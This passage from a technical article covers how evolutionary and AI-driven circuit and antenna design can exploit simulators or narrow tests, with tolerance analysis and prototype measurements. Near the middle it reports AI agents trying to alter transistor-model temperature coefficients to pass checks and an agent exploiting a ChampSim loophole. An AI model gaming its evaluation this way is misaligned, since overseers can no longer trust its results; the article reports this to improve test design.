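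Later work used the same kind of function on a larger scale. *On analysis of fabricated polymorphic circuits* (2010) describes REPOMO32, a chip with 32 configurable elements that can act as NAND or NOR gates depending on the supply voltage. Engineers could use it to build circuits with more than a few such gates, where the gates would be more likely to have trouble driving one another.

### Why a more accurate simulator would not have helped

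The simulator was apparently accurate for all three failed gates, and a perfect simulator running the same tests would have produced nearly the same results. The gates could easily be mistaken for simulator exploits because they had excellent simulated scores but would have disappointed anyone who built and used them.

The earlier model of selection can include this error by splitting the observed score into three parts:

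S = Q + solver error + coverage error

Coverage error is the difference between a design's performance in the test and its performance in use. If performance in use, coverage error and solver error are independent and vary equally, each contributes on average a third of the winner's score. A second solver with unrelated errors, or even a perfect solver, would reproduce two thirds of that score on the same test because the coverage error would be the same, making the design look twice as good as it is.

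In an extreme example from the 2001 paper, one gate works as an AND gate at 27 °C and as an OR gate at 125 °C, with intermediate voltages between those temperatures. Stoica and colleagues evolved it to switch functions, but a search that tested only at 27 °C could accept the same circuit as an ordinary AND gate. Making the simulator more accurate at 27 °C would not reveal the OR function.

The 2004 study shows that engineers should look for missing test conditions before switching to a more accurate solver, because adding three steps to an input sequence usually takes much less effort. The study cannot show what share of suspected simulator exploits are really gaps in test coverage, because its gates were chosen to illustrate particular tests.

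### Recent circuits from AI designers

Large language models can now write SPICE component lists and revise them using simulation results. They add engineering knowledge to the search, but can leave the same gaps if the test is too narrow.

In *AnalogScout* (Long and Zhu, 2026), a language-model agent chose the transistor sizes and currents for several amplifiers, aiming for low power. The program checked the amplifiers' main specifications, such as gain and speed, at nine corners, which are combinations of transistor speed, supply voltage and temperature. It also required every transistor to stay at least 50 millivolts inside its intended operating region, but checked this only at the typical corner.

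Separate scripts then re-measured 156 designs from the agent and several competing methods, and 46 failed. Forty missed only the 50-millivolt margin, which the scripts measured at every corner but the search had tested too narrowly. The other six missed a specification by no more than 0.5%.

These failures are much milder than the OR gate's. The 40 designs still met their performance specifications at all nine corners, and the margin is a precaution. One of the best designs failed because it took about a quarter of a nanosecond (0.15%) longer to settle than the permitted 170 nanoseconds, which many engineers would treat as a false alarm. About a quarter of the designs failed whether they came from the language-model agent (29 of 111) or from an evolution strategy (3 of 12).

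Roy's *CAPER* (2026) tested a language model's designs for comparator latches, circuits that decide which of two voltages is higher. Of the 90 designs that worked with typical transistors at 1.8 volts and 27 °C, 11 failed under other conditions. Given the sample size, the true failure rate for this model and task could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 21%.

In one of the 11, the two input transistors should both have been 10 micrometres wide, but the model had made one 12 micrometres wide and the other 6. A latch tends to settle towards its stronger side, so the mismatch gave one input a permanent advantage. The latch still gave the correct output at the typical condition, but it failed at low supply voltage and high temperature. Simulating the typical condition more accurately would not have revealed the fault.

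Roy also trained a language model to predict such failures from the component list. It classified 78.8% of test latches correctly, while models trained with more general methods stayed near 53%, close to chance. This check could help an engineer decide which designs to simulate first, but it cannot replace the simulations because it is wrong about one time in five.

Some recent benchmarks use much wider tests. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (Zhang et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 circuit design tasks, with two hours for each attempt. The agents knew the specifications but could not see the final tests, which contained between 11 and 2,083 checks per task. Across 2,250 attempts, the success rate ranged from 8% for the weakest agents to 78% for Claude Fable 5.

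The largest set of checks was for a converter that turns a 5-bit number into a voltage. It covered all 32 numbers under 11 operating conditions and in 8 copies with slightly mismatched components. It also included six specific changes from one number to another, because a circuit can reach every voltage correctly and still behave badly while moving between them. The OR gate needed more input changes for the same reason.

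GPT-5.6 Sol was designing a converter from a voltage to one of 16 numbers. It had a fully correct design after 16 minutes but continued to edit it. The version it submitted at 59 minutes passed the checks on its 16 output numbers, signal quality and power, but failed because its output did not rise consistently when the input voltage rose in very small steps. A narrower test would have missed this fault. Among 990 runs with complete records, 15 reached a passing circuit and then submitted a changed one that failed. The agents never saw the final verdict, so they depended on their own tests to notice the damage.

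Evolutionary searches have also begun to test circuits under more conditions. In Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues' *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026), a language model and conventional genetic operators propose circuits that classify iris flowers from four measurements. The program presents the flowers in three shuffled orders, so that a circuit gains less from any one order. It also penalises inputs that connect to anything except a transistor's control terminal, much as the 2004 study did. It simulates every candidate at 17 corners, so a full run takes about 2.2 million simulations.

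The best circuit was 93.3% accurate at the typical corner and averaged 85.9% over all 17 corners. The average is a better guide to how the circuit would perform in use, but it can hide a serious failure. A circuit that was 93.3% accurate at 16 corners and 33.3% accurate, no better than guessing, at the last would average 89.8%. That is higher than the best circuit's average, even though this circuit would be useless at one corner. Also reporting accuracy at the worst corner would reveal such a failure.

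The tests may also be too short. Each flower's measurements last only 8 nanoseconds, and the whole test used in the search lasts less than 3 microseconds. Encouragingly, Uhlich and colleagues observe that the circuit's response does not depend strongly on when a flower appears. But the NAND gate from 2004 also worked for microseconds, so a steady-state calculation would be useful.

Other benchmarks still score designs under a single condition. In *AnalogPortBench*, Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked language models to adapt circuits to a different manufacturing process. They verified their own reference designs at five process corners but tested the models' answers only with typical transistors at 27 °C. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% of its attempts at the easiest tasks, but some of the passing circuits may fail under other conditions, as Roy's latches did. The benchmark does have rules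 against some shortcuts. For example, an input may draw no more than 1 microampere, which would catch many circuits with the AND gate's fault.

Wider tests do not help when the agent changes or exploits the simulator. While developing the 50-task benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found agents trying to alter the temperature coefficients in the transistor models. With altered coefficients, a circuit could pass at every temperature and still fail on a real chip. The final tests therefore use a protected copy of the models, and the agent can submit only its circuit.

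*ArchAgent* (2026) reports a similar problem in processor design. Its AI agent exploited a loophole in ChampSim, a simulator that does not support writes bypassing the processor's last-level cache. The simulator replays recorded activity without checking whether a computation gives the right answer, so running more recordings would not have exposed the error. *ArchAgent* proposes fixing this with a simulator closer to the actual hardware.

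## Monte Carlo and worst-case analysis of manufacturing tolerances

The checks so far simulate a design exactly as the search produced it. But a workshop cannot cut a wire to exactly 8.849 mm, and no two transistors on a chip are identical. In tolerance analysis, engineers therefore simulate copies of the design with slightly different dimensions or component values. They usually do this to predict how many manufactured copies will work, but the results can also expose some designs that work only in simulation.

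### From simulated copies to a yield estimate

Monte Carlo analysis starts with a distribution for every quantity that varies in manufacture. The engineer might give each wire length a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, and each resistor a uniform distribution within 5% of its nominal value. The program draws a random value for each quantity, simulates the resulting copy and records whether it meets the specification. If k of N copies pass, the estimated yield is

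Y = k / N

and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√[Y(1 − Y) / N]

If 188 of 200 simulated copies pass, the estimated yield is 94% with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the true yield is probably between about 91% and 97%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many simulations. For a given yield, the standard error doesn't depend on how many dimensions vary, so 200 copies give as precise an estimate for an antenna with fifty varying dimensions as for one with two.

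If every copy passes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly too optimistic. It is better to ask how low the yield could be before such a clean result became implausible. A design with yield Y passes N independent tests with probability Y^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives

Y = 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 1 − 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 95% confidence, 300 copies without a failure therefore support a yield of at least 99%, and 3,000 support 99.9%. Either figure would satisfy most antenna builders, but a single logic gate has to do far better. If a chip contains a million copies of a gate and needs all of them, a failure rate of one in a million leaves only 37% of the chips working.

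The rule also holds only if the samples played no part in choosing the design. Suppose 10,000 candidates each have a true yield of 90%, and the search tests each one on 50 random copies. A candidate has about a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 tests, so about 50 candidates will pass, and applying the rule would wrongly give each of them a yield of at least 94%. Selection favours designs that had lucky samples, just as it favours designs that benefit from simulator errors. Testing the winner on fresh copies corrects for this.

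Engineers often have to guess the distributions, and correlations between quantities are easy to overlook. Two equal resistors in series divide a voltage in half. If both are 5% too high, the output does not change, but if one is 5% high and the other 5% low, it changes by 5%. Resistors on the same chip tend to vary together, unlike separate resistors from different batches. Correlation can increase the error in an antenna. A badly calibrated cutting machine makes every rod too long by the same proportion, which shifts the whole antenna's frequency, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

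### Worst-case corners

The engineer can set each quantity to its lowest or highest permitted value and simulate all the combinations, or corners, instead of drawing random copies. Six quantities give 64 corners, and twenty give more than a million. The supply and temperature tests of the NAND/NOR gate were a small analysis of this kind.

In *Synthesis of Manufacturable Analog Circuits* (1994), Mukherjee, Carley and Rutenbar explain why automatically designed circuits need such tests more than human designs do. Their program used simulated annealing, a search that repeatedly alters a single design and sometimes accepts a worse version. It exploits an incomplete specification just as evolutionary methods do, though it is not one of them. An earlier version of the program, which simulated only a 5-volt supply, designed an amplifier that met its gain target at 5 volts but lost gain steeply just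 below that. Several of its transistors were at the edge of their intended operating region. A manually designed amplifier did not have this weakness. Another automatic design met its target for output range at 5 volts but failed throughout the lower half of the permitted supply range, from 4.5 to 5 volts.

The improved program looks for the conditions under which the current design performs worst, adds them to its requirements and continues the search. Mukherjee and colleagues tried it on a small amplifier with six varying quantities. In the original design, random differences between supposedly identical transistors could cause an input error of up to 4 millivolts. The new design stayed within the 2 millivolts allowed, but the search took 900 minutes instead of 10. The new transistors were much larger, with each input transistor more than tripling in area. Mismatch is roughly inversely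 proportional to the square root of area, so this change alone would nearly halve the error.

Only about half of the 64 corners affected the result, but the engineer could not have known which ones in advance, because a corner that is harmless for one design may be critical for another. The worst conditions may not even be at a corner. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a temperature-compensated voltage reference, whose largest error can occur in the middle of its temperature range.

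Testing at corners can also reject good designs. If ten dimensions vary independently and normally, the chance that all ten are at least two standard deviations too large is less than one in 10^16, so it would be a mistake to reject an antenna because it fails at that corner. Random copies are better for testing independent variations like these. Corners suit conditions that every unit will eventually meet, such as the hottest and coldest days of the year.

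### Narrow peaks and errors that every copy shares

Small changes to a design will usually remove a false score that depends on a numerical coincidence. With segments 10 mm long, for example, NEC-2 treats two wire ends as connected if they are within 0.01 mm of each other. A search might place two ends 0.009 mm apart and gain several decibels from a connection that does not appear in the drawing. If the program then makes copies of the design and moves each wire by a random tenth of a millimetre or so, the ends will be too far apart in nearly every copy, and the extra gain will disappear. The program has to move intentionally joined wires together, though, or it will break those joints too.

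The effect is easy to calculate if the false gain has a bell-shaped peak. Let b be the height of the peak, w its width (as a standard deviation) in one dimension, and σ the standard deviation of the manufacturing error. The average false gain over many copies is

b × w / √(w² + σ²)

If a peak is 10 dB high and 0.01 mm wide, manufacturing errors of 0.1 mm leave about 1 dB of its height on average. If the peak is equally narrow in three dimensions, only about 0.01 dB remains. A peak 1 mm wide would keep an average of 99.5% of its height in each dimension.

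A real antenna with a very narrow bandwidth also loses performance when its dimensions change slightly, so a large drop does not prove that the design exploited the simulator. The engineer can check by plotting the score against one dimension in very small steps. A real antenna's gain changes continuously, so a sudden jump between two almost identical lengths suggests a numerical cause, such as a broken connection or a change in the number of segments. A smooth, narrow peak that remains after mesh refinement is probably a real resonance. Neither design is worth building with ordinary tools, but only the jump is a reason to distrust the simulator's other results.

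Tolerance analysis is much worse at finding an omission that affects all the copies. If the simulator treats metal as lossless, 300 copies may all have the same false 10 dB. The rule above would then support a yield of at least 99%, but only for antennas made of lossless metal. Some supergain designs will fail the analysis anyway, because their currents must cancel very precisely. In the earlier example of two wires one fiftieth of a wavelength apart, there should be no signal at right angles to the line joining the wires, but a 5% imbalance between the currents produces one more than a third as strong as the signal along the line. The engineer would be right to reject such a design, but the failure would not reveal that the simulator omits copper loss.

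*Design, optimization, and realization of a wire antenna* (Yeğin, 2014) describes an antenna that was insensitive to its component values but still fell short of its simulated gain. Yeğin warns that optimization can produce very sensitive antennas. A genetic algorithm designed the antenna, a wire 2.1 metres tall with resistors and inductors along its length, to work from 20 to 500 MHz. Only one of 40 configurations met the whole specification. Yeğin removed the components that had little effect and changed the others to standard values, such as replacing a 190-nanohenry inductor with a 180 and a 705-ohm resistor with a 680. The simulated performance hardly changed. Moving a component one segment along the wire mattered only for the one nearest the base.

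The gain of the antenna Yeğin built was on average 1.5 dB lower than in the simulation at the four frequencies measured. Yeğin attributes the difference mainly to the small ground plane, which the simulation had assumed was infinite, and also to losses in the transformer that matched the antenna to its cable. Varying the component values in simulation would not have tested the ground-plane assumption, because every simulated copy would have had the same infinite ground plane.

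Engineers can find some of these shared errors by varying the simulator as well as the design. *A Novel Evolutionary Algorithm for Designing Robust Analog Filters* (Li, Zou and Hu, 2018) traces this idea to robotics. Jakobi and colleagues evolved robot controllers in simulation and found that simulated and real behaviour matched best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Jakobi later proposed randomly varying the details of the simulation so that evolution could not exploit them. In antenna design, a program could vary the segment length, conductivity, ground plane size and feed model, though the engineer still has to think of each detail to vary. If Rayno and Linden's search had randomly changed the length of the feed wire, it could not have relied on the wire's inductance.

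### A wire cut a tenth of a millimetre too long

The precision a design needs depends heavily on its frequency and bandwidth. At 8.47 GHz, in a band used to communicate with spacecraft, a quarter-wave wire is about 8.85 mm long. Because the wire's resonant frequency is inversely proportional to its length, a 0.1 mm error shifts the frequency by about 1.1%, or 96 MHz.

The table compares two antennas that must work at exactly 8.47 GHz. Each passes if its resonance moves by less than half its bandwidth. The length errors are normally distributed, and nothing else varies.

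| | 0.5% bandwidth | 10% bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 42 MHz | 847 MHz |
| Largest acceptable shift | 21 MHz | 424 MHz |
| Largest acceptable length error | 0.022 mm | 0.44 mm |
| Yield if the standard deviation is 0.05 mm | 34% | Almost 100% |
| Yield if the standard deviation is 0.1 mm | 18% | Above 99.9% |

To reach a 99% yield, the builder of the narrowband antenna would have to keep the standard deviation below about 0.009 mm.

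The wideband antenna tolerates length errors because it has more bandwidth than it needs. If it had to cover a band 9% wide instead of a single frequency, a margin of only 0.5% would be left on each side. The largest acceptable length error would shrink to 0.044 mm, and the yield with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm would fall to 62%.

A given manufacturing error matters less at lower frequencies because the antennas are larger. The evolved Yagi that lost about 11 dB of gain between 432 and 440 MHz would lose about as much at 432 MHz if all its dimensions were 1.9% too large. For a rod about 35 cm long, that is an error of more than 6 mm, which a careful builder can avoid. Evolution can also produce antennas that tolerate manufacturing errors when the fitness function covers a wide band. Linden evolved another Yagi, a feed for the Arecibo radio telescope, with a bandwidth of 14%.

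### Scoring each candidate on varied copies

Testing only the winning design can reveal that it is too delicate, but the engineer then has to start again. Some searches therefore include manufacturing variation in the fitness function. An early step was to stop assuming ideal parts. In *Evolutionary design of analogue electronic circuits; current status*, Horrocks and Khalifa (1996) point out that conventional optimization usually lets component values take any size, and argue for searching among designs closer to what engineers can build.

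The engineer must choose how to combine the scores of several copies. If x is the design, d_i the random error in copy i, and f the score of one copy, then the two most common choices are

average score = [f(x + d_1) + ... + f(x + d_n)] / n

worst score = the lowest of f(x + d_1), ..., f(x + d_n)

Suppose the specification requires a gain of 10 dB. Half the copies of one antenna reach 12 dB and the other half 9 dB, while every copy of a second antenna reaches 10.1 dB. The first has the higher average, 10.5 dB, but a yield of 50%. Scoring each design by its worst copy correctly favours the second. But this score is unreliable in small samples. If 1% of a design's copies fail badly, ten random copies will include a failure about one time in ten, and fifty copies about four times in ten. Two equally good designs can therefore get very different scores by chance.

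*Yield Predictive Model Characterization* rewards the estimated yield of analog circuits directly, which avoids choosing between the two. Early in a search, however, most designs may have zero yield, in which case the search needs another score to distinguish designs that nearly work from those far from working.

### Filters with 20% errors in every component

In 2018, Li, Zou and Hu tested several ways of including variation in component values when evolving filters, circuits that pass some frequencies and block others. Hu had previously studied the problem with Zhong and Goodman in *Open-Ended Robust Design of Analog Filters Using Genetic Programming* (2005). The 2018 filters were made of resistors, capacitors and inductors, and the program scored each filter by how far its response deviated from an ideal curve at 101 frequencies. The program added a normally distributed error to every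 component, with a standard deviation of 20% of the component's value. This error is much larger than the tolerance of ordinary parts, though it could also represent ageing.

Each method that included variation could use up to a million simulations, and the researchers ran each method 15 times. They then tested 10,000 new random copies of every filter. The last column gives the results for the low-pass filters, which pass low frequencies and block high ones.

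| Method | Designs scored | Simulations per design | Result on new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without variation | 500,000 | 1 | Comparison case |
| One random copy per design | 1,000,000 | 1 | Best average performance |
| Ten random copies per design | 100,000 | 10 | Least variation between copies |
| Search without variation, then tuning of component values | 500,000, then 50,000 | 1, then 10 | Worst on both measures |

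Testing one random copy of each design gave better average performance than testing ten. A single copy gives a poor estimate of how well a design tolerates errors, but it let the search try ten times as many designs. The errors are also new each time, so a family of similar designs can survive for many generations only if its members keep scoring well under different errors. Ten copies gave a better estimate of the variation, and the resulting filters were more consistent. Li, Zou and Hu conclude that the choice depends on the engineer's goal.

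The tuning method started from the best filter found by an ordinary search and changed only the component values, scoring each change on ten random copies. For low-pass filters, the result was slightly worse than with no tuning, although the difference in average performance was not statistically significant. One explanation Li, Zou and Hu offer is that estimates from ten copies were rough enough to mislead the search. This would be the selection effect again, because the search had 50,000 rough estimates to choose from.

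For high-pass filters, which block low frequencies, tuning reduced the standard deviation of the best filter's error from 7.21 to 1.15, but the average error rose. The copies varied less because nearly all of them were mediocre, so the standard deviation alone would have been a misleading measure of success.

When the search could also change the arrangement of components, it found filters that tolerated errors well and still followed the ideal curve closely. The best filters evolved with ten copies also had fewer components than those evolved without variation, which had 39 (low-pass) and 27 (high-pass). The simulations used ideal components and left out the stray capacitance and inductance of a real circuit board. The search may therefore have removed the filters' dependence on exact component values but not their dependence on the absence of these stray effects.

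### Logic gates with randomly varied transistors

In transistors a few tens of nanometres long, the random positions of individual atoms change the voltage at which each transistor switches. A group at the University of York studied this variation, which no factory can completely remove. *Evolving Variability Tolerant Logic* (Hilder, 2010) describes experiments with RandomSPICE, a program that makes copies of a circuit with a different random variation in each transistor.

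In an early experiment, Hilder evolved AND and OR gates from up to 12 transistors and scored every candidate on 20 random copies. The experiment evaluated 170,000 candidates with 3.4 million SPICE simulations, which took about 20 days. The best gates scored higher than conventional ones, but they were very poor designs because they wasted enormous amounts of power through short circuits. The fitness function measured only the output voltage, which could be correct in all 20 copies of a wasteful gate.

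A second failure was harder to notice because every random copy went through the same faulty test, so adding more copies would not have revealed it. Hilder kept the conventional layout of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit when a clock signal arrives, and evolved the widths of its 24 transistors. Across 50 random copies, one design appeared to be more than 30% faster than the standard version while using 25% less power, and its speed varied much less. These results were good enough to arouse suspicion. The test had allowed the data and clock signals to change at the same moment, although in normal use the data must change first. When Hilder applied a standard timing test, the evolved flip-flops failed.

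Variation analysis exposed a weakness in a new circuit. Walker, Hilder and Tyrrell (2009), in *Towards Evolving Industry-Feasible Intrinsic Variability Tolerant CMOS Designs*, evolved new arrangements for XOR gates (whose output is high when exactly one input is high) and XNOR gates (which do the opposite), and analysed the effect of variation afterwards. Hilder then optimized the transistor widths. Across randomly varied copies, the delay of a low-power version of the new XOR gate ranged from 190 to 322 picoseconds, compared with 80 to 86 for a fast version of the conventional gate. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the new arrangement, because low-power gates have narrower transistors, which vary more. But a single simulation with typical transistors would not have revealed the wide range.

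Evolved circuits can be less sensitive to variation than conventional ones. In *Measuring the Performance and Intrinsic Variability of Evolved Circuits*, Walker, Hilder and Tyrrell (2010) found that an evolved circuit for multiplying two-bit numbers was faster than the conventional one and tolerated variation better, though it used more power. Their evolved adder was slower than the conventional one and also used more power.

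Hilder's last experiments included variation from the start and combined worst-case and average scoring. If any of a gate's 50 random copies gave a wrong output, the gate ranked below every gate whose copies all worked. Among working gates, the search favoured low average delay, low power and little variation in delay. It started with gates from a modern library and changed only their transistor widths. Hilder then simulated 100,000 fresh copies of each chosen gate on a large computer network, which took less than eight hours but would have taken months on one machine.

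The delay of the original OR gate ranged from 16.2 to 21.2 picoseconds, and that of the optimized gate from 14.6 to 17.2. Optimization thus narrowed the range from 5.0 to 2.6 picoseconds and improved the average. The benefit was small for a NAND gate, which was probably close to optimal already. The large sample mattered because rare slow gates can limit the speed of a whole chip. In a normal distribution, 50 copies typically span about 4.5 standard deviations, and 100,000 copies about 8.8. Only five of the 100,000 copies of the original OR gate were more than 20% slower than average, so a test of 50 copies would almost certainly have missed them.

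The optimized OR gate is good evidence that evolution can reduce sensitivity to variation, provided the transistor models are right. An error in those models could affect all 100,000 copies.

### Reducing the number of simulations

These searches needed a great deal of computation even for small circuits. Mrazek and Vasicek note in *Acceleration of Transistor-Level Evolution using Xilinx Zynq Platform* that Walker's group needed a cluster of SPICE simulators and still attempted only fairly small problems. Larger circuits take longer to simulate, and the search must simulate many copies of each candidate.

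A program can save most of this work by giving poor designs fewer tests. For example, it could simulate 10,000 candidates once each, test the best 1,000 on 10 copies each, and test the best 20 of those on 1,000 copies each. This takes 40,000 simulations instead of the 10 million needed to test every candidate on 1,000 copies. However, the first round may eliminate a tolerant design with a modest nominal score.

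MOJITO-R, the later version of the building-block program described earlier, addresses this risk by searching at several levels of difficulty at once. According to *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits*, the levels differ in the number of process corners, so the program tests some candidates on a few combinations of transistor properties and others on many. New arrangements can therefore develop under the easier conditions. Because one run returned tens of thousands of designs, the highest estimated yield among them is probably due partly to chance, and the engineer should test that design again on new samples.

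### Pixels that touch only at their corners

Designs made of small metal squares have a tolerance problem where two squares meet diagonally, sharing a corner but no edge. In the drawing, the squares touch at a point of zero width. Manufacturers form the pattern by etching away unwanted copper. If the etching removes 0.02 mm too much from every edge, a gap of about 0.06 mm opens between the squares. If it removes 0.02 mm too little, a copper neck about 0.06 mm wide joins them. This tiny error determines whether current can flow between the squares, which can change a resonance completely.

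Simulators also handle such contacts differently. Many moment-method programs allow current to pass between pieces of a mesh only across a shared edge, so they treat the squares as separate, while another solver may treat them as joined. A finer mesh does not resolve the difference, because the drawing is ambiguous. *Towards Manufacturing-Friendly Shapes in Discrete Topology Optimization* identifies these point contacts as a common defect of computer-optimized shapes.

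Corner contacts are common in random patterns. Four squares meet at each interior grid point, and if each is equally likely to be metal or empty, 2 of the 16 possible arrangements have two metal squares that touch only at the corner. A board of 16 by 16 squares has 225 interior points, so a random pattern contains about 28 corner contacts on average. Rejecting every pattern that contains one would leave the search with almost no candidates.

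Repair is more practical. The program can fill one of the two empty squares at each contact, but this may create a new contact with the next square along, so it has to check the pattern again. It must also simulate the repaired pattern instead of keeping the old score. An encoding can avoid the problem. On a grid with 1 mm spacing, the program can draw every metal square 1.1 mm wide, so that diagonal neighbours overlap by 0.1 mm in each direction. They then stay joined even if etching removes 0.02 mm too much from every edge. The search can no longer keep diagonal neighbours separate, but every connection in the simulation will also exist on the board.

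Photonic chips, which guide light through microscopic patterns, have similar errors when edges move during manufacture. For both kinds of structure, the program can simulate each candidate as drawn, with all its edges moved inwards, and with them all moved outwards, then use the worst of the three scores. If a pattern includes a corner contact, the contact will be open in one version and closed in another, so the pattern will score well only if the connection hardly matters. This takes three simulations per candidate instead of hundreds, and it suits etching, which tends to remove too much or too little across the whole board. It does not cover independent defects, such as a single missing square, so the engineer still needs to simulate copies of the final design with random errors.

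## Building and measuring prototypes

A prototype can reveal errors that all the simulated copies share, because it includes physical details the engineer may have left out of the model, such as the resistance of the copper, the edges of the ground plane and the connector on the feed. But measurements have errors too, and some are as large as the simulator errors the engineer hopes to find.

### How engineers measure an antenna

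An antenna has the same radiation pattern when it receives as when it transmits, so engineers can simulate it transmitting and measure it receiving. They send a steady signal from a second antenna, rotate the antenna under test and record how much power it picks up at each angle.

The two antennas must be far enough apart. Close to any antenna there are fields that store energy without radiating it, and these would distort the result. Linden notes that they die away within a few wavelengths. Large antennas need more distance, because the arriving waves should be nearly flat across them. The usual rule is

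distance > 2D²/λ

where D is the width of the larger antenna and λ is the wavelength. For some of the Yagis, Linden used a transmitting dish 1.2 metres wide and a wavelength of about 17 centimetres, for which the rule gives 17 metres.

Echoes are another source of error. Engineers measure small antennas in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs radio waves. Longer distances require an outdoor range, where the ground and the weather can affect the signal. If the main beam points at the transmitter, an echo 30 dB weaker than the direct signal changes a reading by at most 0.3 dB. The error can be much larger when the engineer turns the antenna to measure a side beam. If that beam is 25 dB weaker than the main one, and the main beam now points at the source of the echo, the antenna receives the echo only 5 dB more weakly than the direct signal. The reading can then be up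 to 3.9 dB too high or 7.2 dB too low.

Engineers find an antenna's absolute gain by comparing it with a reference antenna, usually a metal horn of known gain. Linden's horn had an uncertainty of 0.17 dB (one standard deviation), and reflections from the terrain changed the readings by about 0.3 dB either way. Linden estimated a total uncertainty of about 0.5 dB for absolute gain and 0.3 dB for comparisons between two antennas.

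A poor match between antenna and cable also lowers the reading, by

loss in dB = −10 log₁₀{1 − [(VSWR − 1) / (VSWR + 1)]²}

With a VSWR of 3, the loss is 1.25 dB. Engineers measure the VSWR with a network analyser, which sends a known signal down the cable and records how much comes back. The surroundings have little effect on this measurement, but the connectors can distort it. If an antenna has a true VSWR of 1.2 and a connector alone would have 1.1, the analyser can show anything from 1.09 to 1.32, depending on whether the two reflections cancel or add.

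### The antennas of the 1990s

Linden worked with Edward Altshuler, who had already designed similar wire antennas by conventional methods. They used NEC-2 to evolve several antennas, then built and measured them. Linden wanted to be sure the search was "not exploiting some weakness in the simulator".

| Antenna | Quantity | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded monopole (a vertical wire with a folded element) | Gain variation across the sky | Under 1.25 dB | Under 4 dB over nearly all the sky |
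| Seven-wire crooked antenna | Gain variation more than 10° above the horizon | Under 4 dB | About 6 dB |
| Conventional Yagi | Highest gain | 17.1 dBi | 16.2 dBi |
| Evolved Yagi | Highest gain | 17.6 dBi | 17.0 dBi |
| Evolved Yagi for the Arecibo telescope | Strongest side beam, relative to the main beam | 25 to 28 dB weaker | 23 to 28 dB weaker |

Linden blames most of the extra variation in the first two antennas on the edges of the metal sheet beneath them. The finite-sheet simulation described earlier supports this explanation for the crooked antenna.

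Linden wrote in a summary that measurement confirmed the monopole's average gain variation of only 0.4 dB. That seems generous, since the measured gain differed by up to 4 dB between directions. But the antenna gave the broad coverage Linden wanted. Between 1,400 and 1,800 MHz, its gain varied by about 6 dB in both simulation and measurement.

One of the monopole's wires was 2.4 mm long, less than three times its radius, so the design would have failed the rule that segments should be longer than eight radii. The reasonable agreement between simulation and measurement suggests that rejecting it would have been a mistake, at least for the radiation pattern. But Linden did not measure the monopole's absolute gain, so the test could not have revealed power lost as heat. NEC-2 gave an impedance of 133 + j229 ohms, which would reflect about 69% of the power on a 50-ohm cable. The fitness function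 did not include impedance matching.

Linden also built a six-wire version of the crooked antenna. It worked best at 1,550 MHz instead of 1,600 MHz because the wires did not have exactly the intended dimensions. At 1,550 MHz, its radiation pattern matched the simulation well. The shift did little harm because this antenna covered a wide band.

The Yagis provide a stronger test because Linden measured their absolute gain and built a conventional Yagi for comparison. The outdoor range did not work well below 800 MHz, so Linden made quarter-size models and measured them at four times the frequency. Apart from small differences in metal loss, such a model behaves like the full-size antenna.

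The evolved Yagi had 0.6 dB less gain than NEC-2 predicted, and the conventional Yagi had 0.9 dB less. Linden attributes this to uncertainty about the reference horn, but that alone is unlikely to explain it, since 0.6 dB is more than three times the horn's standard deviation. Loss in the copper rods and the plastic pipe that held them may have contributed. The conventional antenna fell short by at least as much as the evolved one, so the shortfall probably didn't come from the search exploiting a flaw in the simulation.

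The evolved Yagi had 0.8 dB more gain than the conventional one in the measurements and 0.5 dB more in the simulation. These two differences agree within the uncertainty of 0.3 dB. The evolved Yagi's gain fell sharply at higher frequencies, as NEC-2 had predicted.

However, these gains include a correction for mismatch. The evolved Yagi had a VSWR between 2.5 and 3.0 over most of the band, so connecting it directly to a 50-ohm cable would lose about 0.9 to 1.25 dB, which is more than its advantage over a well-matched conventional Yagi. The measurement confirmed the simulation, but a user would need a matching device to benefit from the extra gain.

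The Arecibo antenna was meant to collect the radio waves that the telescope's dish concentrates, while rejecting interference from nearby radio and television towers. Linden therefore wanted every side beam to be at least 25 dB weaker than the main beam between 223 and 243 MHz. The simulated antenna met this goal across the whole band, but a one-sixth-scale model missed it by up to 2 dB at 5 of the 13 frequencies measured in that band. An echo could easily cause such a difference, as the earlier example shows, but so could rods half a millimetre too long or too short, and the published figures are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

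At the edges of a wider band, the physical model matched its cable better than NEC-2 predicted. Near 251 MHz, the predicted VSWR was 8.5, but the measured value was about 3.5. Simulation had also underestimated the performance of the folded dipole discussed earlier.

### Space Technology 5

The three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006, carried an evolved antenna that Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The project is one of the best-documented examples of an evolved antenna going through several checks.

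Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the first design. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz. Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic at angles between 40° and 80° from straight up. (The unit dBic compares an antenna with an ideal one that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in all directions.)

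The searches simulated antennas in NEC-4 on an infinite ground plane, because the satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and simulating the antenna on all of it would have taken too long. One search evolved antennas with branching arms, and the other evolved antennas with unbranched arms. The branching search simulated several copies of each design with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, then used the worst score. Lohn and colleagues noticed that this also tended to produce antennas that worked over a wider range of frequencies.

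After the searches, the researchers simulated the designs on a finite ground plane with the size and shape of the satellite's top. They then built the best antenna from each search and tested the branching one in an anechoic chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. All the simulations used NEC-4, so the chamber test was the first check that did not depend on NEC-4's formulas.

Lohn and colleagues call the branching antenna "100% compliant" with the performance requirements, but its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits of 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. They blame a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that the antenna would meet the limits with proper matching. This is plausible, since one imperfect connector can add 0.1 to a VSWR of 1.2. Repeating the measurement with a better match would have shown whether they were right. The excess mattered little, because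 even an antenna with a VSWR of 1.5 loses less than 0.2 dB of signal power to the mismatch.

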